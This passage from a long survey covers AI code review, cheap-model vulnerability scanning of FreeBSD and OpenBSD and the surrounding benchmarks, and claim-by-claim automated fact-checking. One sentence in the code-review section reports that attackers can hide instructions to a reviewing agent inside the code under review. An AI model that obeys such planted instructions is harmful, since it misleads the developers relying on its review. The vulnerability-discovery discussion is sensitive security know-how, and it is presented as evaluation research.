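CRBugBench suggests the opposite for a newer pair of models. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 55.0% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 33.0%, with lists of about the same length. Sonnet 5 also used extended reasoning and processed almost four times as much text, so the difference isn't purely due to depth.

Kumar and colleagues found that every model did far worse on real pull requests than on planted bugs. The smaller model's F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066. They attribute the drop mainly to the size of the change, since F1 was 0.657 on changes of under ten lines and 0.043 on the longest. But the short changes all had planted bugs and the long ones were all real, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of realism. Errors in the answer key may also have lowered the scores on real pull requests, because a program marked every line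 that a bug fix had removed or altered as the location of the bug, and some of those lines may have been harmless.

The researchers also conclude that combining two models makes reviews worse, but the figures behind this can't be right as described. They report that recall fell from 29.3% to 22.6% when they added the larger model's findings to the smaller one's. Keeping every finding from both models can't reduce the number of bugs caught if the scoring stays the same.

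### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. The essay presents no new data. It claims that agents can find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed at a lower cost than people. It also argues that having people review AI-written code is a dead end. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle mistake, and a hurried reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents write code faster.

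The point about the queue is hard to dispute. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, also see review, rather than writing code, as what limits large open-source projects. The evidence that people lose attention and accept answers when those answers are usually right supports the worry about hurried approval. These are reasons to think human review is weak, but removing it could still do harm.

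In CRBugBench, removing the human reviewers would reduce the share of bugs caught from 82.1% to 71.9%, and removing the agent would reduce it to 50%. The size of each drop depends on the even split between the two kinds of bug, but removing either would lower the share caught with any mix of the two. Whether the human contribution is worth the reviewers' time depends on how much damage the extra bugs would do. Monperrus reports that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, but does not estimate that damage.

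The essay calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic. They are fast, with Claude Opus 5 taking about ten minutes while many human reviews take a day or more. But Sashiko, at least, isn't deterministic. The Linux Foundation warns that it may find different bugs when it reviews the same patch again.

Monperrus recognises that an agent may overlook mistakes it tends to make when writing code, and recommends using several independent agents, possibly based on different models. But in CRBugBench, merging reviews from three different models raised average recall by only 2.5 percentage points over GPT-5.6 Sol alone, and in the Selenium task every model was misled by the same comment. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

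Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change suits the long-term design of a system. Monperrus replies that reviewers seldom make this judgment, and that it belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. However, most of the human comments that Crupi and colleagues collected were about refactoring. ChatGPT-4 Turbo repeated few of them, and CRBugBench doesn't test whether newer agents would do better.

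People may also lose the ability to review code if they stop practising. In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) points out that Sashiko relies on expensive computing time donated by a company, and that the donations may end. Corbet hopes kernel developers will still be able to do their own reviews if that happens.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Yang and colleagues would let agents work unsupervised only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. They disagree about everything in between, including the ordinary features and bug fixes that Monperrus would leave to agents. In CRBugBench, bug fixes were among the changes in which agents were most likely to miss a new bug, perhaps because the agents focused on whether the fix worked.

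## Scanning a whole codebase with cheap models

A code reviewer checks one change at a time, but many security flaws are in code that nobody has touched for years. Finding them means searching the whole codebase. The kernel of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, has about 7.5 million lines in 35,000 files. At the 400 lines an hour that the Cisco article recommends, one person would need 18,750 hours to read it, or more than nine years of full-time work.

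The search has three steps: choosing which code to examine, recognising a flaw, and confirming that it is real. In the catch formula, the first step sets c and the second sets p. The third determines how many false alarms reach the code's maintainers. A program can go through every file in a directory without understanding any of them, whereas recognising a flaw may take detailed knowledge of memory handling or network protocols. Often the best way to confirm a flaw is to run the software and watch it fail.

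### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because of the model's skill with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it had an interest in the claim. Outsiders could check little of it because Anthropic withheld the details of the vulnerabilities that were still unrepaired, which were more than 99% of them.

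In Anthropic's harness, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A separate agent then examines each file, starting with the highest rated. It reads the code for possible bugs and runs the program to test them. A final agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important. Anthropic ran this harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000, and found several dozen problems besides the old flaw. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

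Within two days, the security company AISLE published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. In it Fort, who founded the company, argued that cheap models can search everywhere, so a thousand adequate detectives will find more than a brilliant one who has to guess where to look. AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities that runs on models from several companies, so it benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than access to one particular model.

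This is the same argument as for the cheap model that reads all 200 passages. But Anthropic's harness also sent many copies of Mythos to different files, so the choice is between many cheap searches and fewer expensive ones. The better choice depends on how much p differs between the models.

Fort tested how well cheap models recognise a flaw by giving eight of them a single FreeBSD function in which Mythos had found one. The function copies data from the network into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits, which is a common mistake. All eight models reported it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognise because it arises only when several conditions occur together, each of which looks harmless alone. One model explained it fully, but another called the code robust.

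Fort acknowledged that these tests left out the first step, because the models received the right function and some information about where its data came from. The tests also left out the third step. A reader soon pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then gave both versions to six models, three times each. They flagged the faulty version all 18 times and the repaired version 12 times. Three models flagged the repaired version every time, two did so once or twice, and only one never did.

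The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weaker than it looks, since a model that called every function vulnerable would have got the same score. But the repaired function is an unusually hard test because it still closely resembles the faulty one, so the models would presumably flag less of the kernel's ordinary code.

### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to search the whole file for the same two flaws. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried each file eight times. In 80 attempts, they named the right function as their main finding only three times and never fully described either flaw. In another 18 attempts, they mentioned the right function but put a different bug first.

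Most of the models did better when they were given only the faulty function. Claude Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file attempts, but with the function alone it identified at least two of the flaw's three elements every time. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a model given one function can't name the wrong one. The scoring also relied on key terms, so one answer from DeepSeek R1 got full marks for mentioning all three elements even though it concluded that the code was safe.

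Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked, and that recognising a flaw from such a description is far easier than discovering it. It recommends having a conventional program pick out suspicious code for a model to examine. Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it stands to gain from this advice, but its results support showing the model only selected code.

Even when nobody knows where the flaw is, a harness can reduce how much code the model reads at once by giving it one function at a time. The OpenBSD flaw is in a 179-line function in a 4,461-line file, so a model that reads the whole file has about 25 times as much code to consider. But each additional function is another chance for a false alarm.

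Some flaws are hard to find even when a model has the right file and tools for searching it. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models three attempts each at finding six flaws that public evidence links to Mythos. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw three times and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg twice, and a Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw once. No model found any of the other four when looking for it, though GPT-5.5 came across one of them while searching the same file for another flaw.

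The third model, Kimi K2, never found the FreeBSD flaw, although it had recognised the flaw every time in Fort's isolated function. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right suspicion from the many that arise within a file. David and Gervais report that the models usually settled early on a plausible flaw that wasn't the target. Their harness took only one finding per attempt, so a model that chose the wrong suspicion got no credit for anything else it had noticed.

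No model found the flaw in the shortest file, 518 lines from the Linux kernel, so file length wasn't the only obstacle. The code allows two related settings to be inconsistent, and the harm appears only in other parts of the kernel that use them. A model could therefore examine every line of the file and still not see why the inconsistency matters.

David and Gervais work at University College London and don't appear to have a product at stake, but they made only nine attempts per flaw, compared with Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all nine would fail 91% of the time. Not all the models were current, since the one the study calls Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of a model from May 2025.

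### A kernel scan for less than $100

A week after the first reply, Fort's *System Over Model* reported a test that included choosing where to look. The test used nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that treats every file the same way. A model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then looks for flaws. It reviews each finding in several rounds and rejects the doubtful ones. The scanner never runs the code.

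Fort ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings remained after the review rounds. Fort ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's developers had confirmed some of them by the time the post appeared. One was a memory error that had apparently been in the networking code for 26 years, though its severity was still undecided.

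The computing for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all related tests cost less than $100, not including the time spent examining the findings. Fort doesn't report how many of the top 30 to 40 findings were real, and nobody knows how many flaws the scan missed. The scan does show that a very cheap model can find old bugs in heavily reviewed code without anyone pointing it to the right file.

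The review rounds also prevented many of the false alarms on repaired code. Three models took part in both of Fort's FreeBSD tests. When they saw only the function, they flagged the faulty version nine times out of nine and the repaired version four times out of nine. With the scanner, they had the whole file to search, which was much more code. They reported the flaw only six times out of nine, but wrongly reported it in the repaired version just once.

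The scanner may also explain why Fort's whole-file results were better than Semgrep's. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner, but named it as its main finding in only two of eight attempts with Semgrep's simple prompt. Fort's prompts included advice on common memory errors, and the scanner could report several findings per file. Fort still expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with its commercial system.

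Such a scan can leave people a lot to read. In an outside test described in *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. The scanner flagged 157 possible defects and kept 30 after review. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which wasn't the flaw Mythos had found. Gemma had identified the function containing that flaw but hallucinated a safety check.

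Gemma missed the flaw through bad luck, since it found the flaw all 17 times when clearbluejar scanned the file again. Repeated scans therefore corrected the miss, but they wouldn't have removed the 29 false alarms. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept the Mythos flaw in all five trials in which clearbluejar supplied it. Someone still had to check the five remaining findings by hand. The researcher sells a course on building such systems and tested only a small part of one kernel, but others can repeat the test with the published files.

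### Repeating and mixing models

Larger tests give a better idea of how much repeated passes add. For HoF-Bench, published in July 2026, Simecek and colleagues collected 95 vulnerabilities from eight open-source projects. Ten inexpensive models each made four passes over the affected files, once with a generated briefing and once without. A model got credit only if it identified the same code, cause, means of attack and harm as the public record.

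The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities in four passes. On average, a single pass found about 36% of the vulnerabilities and four passes found 53%. The extra passes added roughly 12 to 20 vulnerabilities per model. Four passes would have found about 83% if the passes had been independent and every vulnerability had been equally easy to notice. The actual gain was much smaller because the models found some vulnerabilities almost every time and others almost never.

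Mixing models was more efficient than repeating the best one:

| Passes | Vulnerabilities found, out of 95 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna | 65 | $128 |
| One pass by each of the four best models | 68 (expected) | Not given |
| Twelve passes across three cheap models | 70 | $66 |
| Four passes by each of the ten models | 84 | Not given |

The twelve mixed passes found five more vulnerabilities at about half the cost. Some of the gain came from running more passes, but the four best models, run once each, also found slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna did in four passes. The differences are small, and Simecek and colleagues call the four-model comparison exploratory.

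The generated briefings did little to help the models find vulnerabilities. With them, the models found 54.1% of the vulnerabilities instead of 51.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of separate findings that users would have to read rose by about a quarter, from 1,664 to 2,088.

The ten models missed eleven vulnerabilities in all 40 passes with briefings. Nine of those were in C, the language most operating systems are written in. The median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in web code, a single file often shows where outside data enters, whereas a flaw in C may depend on what happened across many function calls. That would make many of the C vulnerabilities non-local. Vulnerabilities in longer files were also harder to find, both overall and within C.

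HoF-Bench gives models the right files and measures only recall. An AI judge decided what counted as a match, and no person audited it. All the researchers worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and the vulnerabilities all came from the company's own list of discoveries. AISLE's AI system had found them all, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that such systems can't find. The vulnerabilities were also public, so the models may have learned about some of them in training. No leading model was tested, so the results can't show how many of the 11 vulnerabilities that every tested model missed would have been caught with greater depth.

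A study from October 2026 avoids some of these problems. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, scanned about 150 files from a program whose flaws were not yet public. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each, then checked the findings by independent review and, where feasible, by running the code. Together the runs found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs, and 38 (14.3%) turned up with only one combination. These are the results for eight of the models:

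| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities per run | Reports not confirmed | Cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.0 | 30.1% | $0.10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

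Price didn't reliably predict how many vulnerabilities a model found. GPT-5.6 Luna found more than GPT-5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost per vulnerability, with a somewhat larger share of unconfirmed reports. But the cheapest model in the table found only 21 vulnerabilities per run, and the study didn't test how many it would find with many more runs. The total of 265 is also incomplete, because other experiments on the same program found 65 more confirmed flaws, some of them ordinary bugs, that all 48 of these runs missed.

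Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether a better harness helps weaker models more. Replacing a minimal prompt with a detailed one and a map of how the program's functions call each other raised Gemma's yield from 13 to 25.5 vulnerabilities per run and left GPT-5.5's at 80. But every model except Gemma, the weakest of the four, did better with the detailed prompt alone than with the map added. GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, found 71.5 vulnerabilities per run with the prompt alone and 42 with the map. They ran each setting only twice, so chance could have affected these results a lot. Both researchers work at the investment firm Georgian, and the scanner they used came from another company, Vercel.

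Studies disagree about how repeatable these scans are. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results in three identical runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws that a model found turned up in all five runs, but only 14% of its other reports did. This suggests that a team could filter reports well by discarding any that appeared only once. In HoF-Bench, though, 62% of the successful detections happened in only some of the four passes, so the same rule would discard many real vulnerabilities.

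The difference probably comes from the kind of flaws tested. Snyk used small test programs and counted a flaw as known only if its own conventional scanner had already reported it, and such flaws are likely to be easy to recognise. Snyk sells that scanner, and reports that didn't match the scanner's weren't necessarily false. Voting works best on flaws that a model notices nearly every time, and repeated runs are least necessary for finding those.

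### Ten cheap runs against one expensive run

The strongest result for repeated cheap scanning comes from *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, September 2026), which describes a scanner built from the public history of security fixes. The system turned 2,710 past fixes into 1,033 rules, each describing a kind of dangerous operation and the conditions that make it unsafe. An ordinary program finds every place in a codebase where such an operation occurs and discards those that are clearly harmless. A model then checks the remaining places against the relevant rule, in small batches.

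The researchers ran this scanner ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, using the small model GPT-5-mini. In each run, the scanner checked the same 8,115 places and reported between 125 and 147 as flawed. Across all ten runs, it reported 243 different places, 56 of them in every run and 55 in only one.

Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked the same places once each. A single GPT-5-mini run had reported 72% to 78% of the places each of them reported, and the ten runs together had reported 97% to 99%. Since the 243 places are only 3% of those examined, this agreement can't be a coincidence. When the question was narrowed to one operation and one rule, the small model reported nearly the same places as the larger ones.

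Ten small-model runs cost about $1,610, at about $161 each, while one run of GPT-5.5, a leading model, cost $900. Five small-model runs would have cost about $805 and, on average, reported 86% of the places that the ten reported together. GPT-5.6 Luna cost less per run than either, at $71.

The 97% to 99% figure measures agreement between models before anyone had run the code to check the findings. If GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 both mistook a safe operation for a dangerous one, the result counted as successful coverage. Some other models judged the same places very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight, and the study didn't establish whether it had missed real flaws or avoided false alarms.

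Recall of known vulnerabilities was far lower. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but only five were among the 8,115 places that reached the model. The scanner went through the whole codebase but never selected 14 of the others, eight of them because it had no rule for that kind of flaw, and its filter discarded the remaining two. A typical run reported one of the five (about 5% recall), and the ten runs together reported four (19%). Even a model that judged all 8,115 places correctly would have found only the five, or 24%.

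The scanner did better on wolfSSL, an encryption library with 64 known vulnerabilities in the version tested. Using GPT-5-mini, it found 33 of them. OpenAI's scanning system found 22 using GPT-5.5, Anthropic's found 15 using Claude Opus 4.8, and Visa's found three using the same Claude model. A cheap model in a specialised harness found more of the known vulnerabilities than leading models in other harnesses, but it also produced 103 findings, about twice as many as OpenAI's system. The other two systems produced at most 26 each. The researchers all work at IBM and tested their own system against competitors' systems on a single program.

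Of the 64 flaws, 21 were not found by any system. In one of them, the code reused a value that an encryption method must use only once. Each use looks correct on its own, and the flaw is visible only when a reader compares successive messages. A rule that checks a single operation can't detect this, so more passes with the same rules wouldn't have caught it.

### Which steps breadth can take over

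A broad scan requires much less skill in guessing where to look, provided that the harness examines everything. Fort's scan didn't need an expert to choose which FreeBSD kernel files to check. The scan of Pillow shows how easily a harness can lose this advantage, because if a rule or filter excludes a flaw, every pass will miss it.

Breadth can make up for a low p in recognising flaws, but not for a blind spot. Cheap models reliably recognise common mistakes when shown the right code, and using a mix of models catches a wider range of flaws. They do much worse on flaws that depend on distant code or on a sequence of events. A harness also needs a sufficiently capable model. On the blog of the internet registry APNIC, security researcher Niels Provos described an open-source system he built in which agents share a journal of their findings. With GLM 5.1, a mid-range model, the system found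 an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, but a smaller model couldn't run it at all.

Provos had added the OpenBSD flaw himself in 1998, and his system identified it using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a publicly available model. But he pointed the system at the old code, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the new flaw in the library.

Running a program gives better evidence of a flaw than having a model reread the code. Asking models to recheck their own findings removes many false alarms but also loses real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the models discarded about 10% of the real flaws they had found. Carlini and colleagues report that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier Claude model had found with the help of a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs. Such tools don't exist for every kind of flaw. For example, a program that lets the wrong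 person read a file may appear to be working normally.

Running the code is also slow, so a broad scan can produce suspicions faster than even an automated system can confirm them. Across 14 programs, including wolfSSL but not Pillow, IBM's scanner produced 2,933 findings. The confirmation stage had processed 2,125 of them, rejecting 1,099 and obtaining evidence from the running program for 644. The other 808, most of them in FreeBSD, were still untested.

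Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose sharply after its release, but so did spending on the search, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

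Results from curl, a heavily reviewed program for transferring data, support some of this caution. Several AI scanners had already examined it before Mythos, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. AISLE later announced that its system had found six of the ten curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication in late August 2026, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly found none. This is the vendor's own account, and because its commercial system uses a range of models, the result is better evidence for the harness than for cheap models.

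Nobody has yet published the experiment that would settle the dispute. It would give a cheap model and Mythos the same codebase, harness and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each found and the time people spent on false alarms. About $20,000, the amount Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, would buy many thousands of attempts by a cheap model, which would show whether its chance of finding flaws like the one in OpenBSD is low or zero.

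## Checking facts claim by claim

To check a claim about a drug trial, an evaluator has to compare it with a source, whereas a security scanner can sometimes confirm a flaw by running the program. Automated fact-checkers usually split a text into single claims and look up every one, which gives them the same wide coverage as a reviewer that goes through a paper passage by passage.

### From a paragraph to a score

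A language model usually does the splitting. With the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model skips any sentence that contains nothing to verify. It rewrites each remaining sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the drug trial", and stops processing that sentence if the context doesn't make clear what "it" refers to. Then it divides the rewritten sentence into claims. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the claims have to keep every negation, quantity, date and "may", because dropping one can change the meaning.

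The program next searches for evidence about each claim, and a model reads the results and gives a verdict. The final score is usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Suppose the company that makes the drug publishes this summary: "The trial enrolled 421 patients at nine hospitals. Among patients who completed it, 70% of those on the drug improved, compared with 50% of those on a placebo." The pipeline checks it against the trial's records:

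| Claim | Trial records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug trial enrolled 421 patients | 412 patients | Not supported |
| The drug trial took place at nine hospitals | Nine hospitals | Supported |
| 70% of patients who completed the trial on the drug improved | 98 of 140 | Supported |
| 50% of patients who completed the trial on the placebo improved | 95 of 190 | Supported |

The pipeline catches the false number and gives the summary a score of 75%. If the company changes 421 to 412, the score rises to 100%. Both percentages in the summary are true, but the comparison is misleading because 66 of the 206 patients who started on the drug left early, compared with 16 of the 206 on the placebo. If none of those who left improved, the drug helped 48% of the patients who started on it and the placebo helped 46%. The summary also doesn't mention that the drug made many patients ill, which anyone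 deciding whether to take it would need to know.

### FActScore and SAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of score for AI-written text. The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42% of the claims by InstructGPT, 58% of those by ChatGPT and 71% of those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check, so the researchers also built an automatic version. Its best variants gave scores within two percentage points of the human ones.

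An evaluator can get the overall score right while misjudging many individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If it approves ten false claims and rejects ten true ones, the score is still exactly right. Labelling ChatGPT's claims at random would have given a score only 8.3 points off.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested individual verdicts instead. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and FActScore agreed with the majority on 70.0% of them. It erred mainly because it checked each claim against only one Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty didn't mention it.

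SAFE, which Wei and colleagues described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), searches Google instead, by default five times per claim. They reported that it agreed with the FActScore freelancers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost about $0.19 per text, a twentieth of what the freelancers cost. However, the freelancers had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web, so its record in the disputed cases partly reflects better sources rather than better judgment.

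In the test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE agreed on 84.5% of claims with people who could also search the web, and it took 28 minutes and $0.49 per text. Their own system checks Wikipedia first and makes a single Google search only if that fails. It reached 89.3% agreement in 7 minutes for $0.07. They found that SAFE's extra searches often returned the same results, and that irrelevant results could mislead the model. Five searches for one claim therefore provide much less evidence than five independent checks would.

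*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that fact-checking agents matched the correct answers more often than human annotators did, and suggests that the annotators may have been tired or short of time. But such results depend heavily on the setup. Changing little more than the prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78%.

### How many false claims get through

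High agreement can hide low recall. If 90% of the claims in a text are true, an evaluator that approves everything will be right 90% of the time. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, therefore measured how many unsupported claims each evaluator approved. These are the results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of texts with human labels. VeriScore and VeriFastScore are later pipelines of the same general kind as SAFE, and the number of searches is an average over this set and one other:

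| Evaluator | Unsupported claims approved | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89.7% | 0 |
| SAFE | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 19.2 |
| FActScore | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42.1% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 35.9% | 3.1 |

SAFE made the most searches and still approved more unsupported claims than any other system that searched. EAVer, the researchers' own system, groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and keeps short notes on what it finds to use for later claims. It also had the best overall score when the scoring included true claims, so it didn't succeed just by rejecting more. The comparison is rough because the systems split texts differently and the scoring had to match their claims to the ones people had labelled.

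EAVer runs on a small model trained on examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, and it let through fewer unsupported claims than Opus did from memory. Only EAVer could look anything up, so the result shows that access to sources can make up for a large difference in what two models know, not that the small model is the deeper evaluator. EAVer still approved more than a third of the unsupported claims.

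Fact-checkers do worse in medicine. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used AI answers to questions about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the errors. The paper's best search method picked ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million, and GPT-5.4 judged the claim against them. This pipeline refuted only 25.6% of the errors in a subset that five clinicians had double-checked, compared with 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research papers. The collection contained about 90% of the evidence for SciFact, but nobody knows whether evidence about a given error in an AI answer exists anywhere.

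Huang and colleagues then used another AI model to find which step had failed. Only 14.5% of the passages met every criterion, such as covering the right group of patients and clearly supporting or contradicting the claim. GPT-5.4's reasoning about the passages was sound in 89% of cases, which suggests that it usually reasoned well from poor evidence. Letting it reason for eight times as long did not raise recall, and searching Google instead of the collection lowered recall to 17.4% at best.

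Mistral Small 3, the smallest of the six models tested, had the highest recall in that study, at 34.9%. Its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases, the lowest share of the six, and the researchers conclude that many of its catches were lucky guesses. Recall alone would have made it look like the deepest evaluator.

Poor searches also cause false alarms. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which a model had failed to approve a supported claim. In 36%, the search had not found the supporting passage. In about 55%, the model had the evidence but applied a stricter standard than its instructions were meant to set. Fewer than 10% were mistakes in reasoning about evidence the model had seen.

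Splitting seems to cause fewer errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One misstated the original, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But accurate splitting doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence on whether splitting helps, because it can add noise as well as accuracy.

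### Checks that need almost no understanding

A program can find some factual errors by calculation, without a language model. Psychology papers often report results in the form "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The 28 depends on the number of participants, the 2.0 measures the strength of the result, and p is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. A program called statcheck calculates p from the first two numbers for every result it can read, then checks it against the reported value, allowing for rounding. In this example p comes to .055, but statcheck accepts the result because the 2.0 could have been rounded down from almost 2.05, which would put p just under .05.

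Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. Only 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent with the other numbers reported for the same result, and in 1.4% the error changed whether the result counted as statistically significant. But a typical article contained 11 results, so 49.6% of articles had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one that affected significance. Researchers and reviewers could have found these errors with a calculator.

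Statcheck checks fewer results than it seems to. In 49 articles that people had checked by hand, it detected only 67.5% of the results, mostly because it skips tables and results that aren't in the standard American Psychological Association format. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that replacing a comma with a semicolon can make it miss a result. Böschen wrote a competing program, but anyone can repeat these tests.

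Statcheck also raises false alarms. It reported 56 inconsistencies in the 49 articles. Eleven were values that authors had properly adjusted because they ran several tests, and another eleven were "p = .000", which is strictly impossible but had been accepted by the human checkers.

Even so, statcheck seems to help when journals use it. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two psychology journals that added it to peer review with two similar journals that did not, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it, but those journals chose to adopt it and may have become stricter in other ways too.

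Biologists have a similar problem with images, such as one photograph presented as the result of two experiments. Bik, Casadevall and Fang screened 20,621 biomedical papers by eye and reported in 2016 that 3.8% contained problematic figures. In 2023, Sholto David compared manual search with a program called Imagetwin on papers from the journal *Toxicology Reports*. The program found almost all of the 63 suspect papers David had identified, and 41 David had missed. A program can easily compare all 780 pairs in a set of 40 images, which would be tedious for a person. Someone still has to decide whether a duplicate is fraud, a mistake or a legitimate reuse.

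Fabricated citations are another error that takes patience rather than expertise to find. AI models sometimes invent references, and a single search will usually show whether a cited paper exists. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report at least 100 invented citations in the 4,841 papers they checked from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* puts the number of affected papers at 51, and Fortune (2026) puts it at 53, or about 1% of the total. At least three reviewers had read each affected paper. GPTZero sells the detector it used. The conference's organisers replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

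The problem may be more common than that. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two fabricated references, counting references to real papers with a largely wrong list of authors. One of its scans cost about $0.04 per paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

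These checks still need people to confirm what they flag. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. The researchers were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated, but many probably cite real papers carelessly.

### What a list of claims leaves out

A pipeline that only checks the claims in a text can't detect missing ones. Min and colleagues give the example of an AI-written biography of Mary I of England that explains that she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Even if every claim is true, the reader won't understand what happened.

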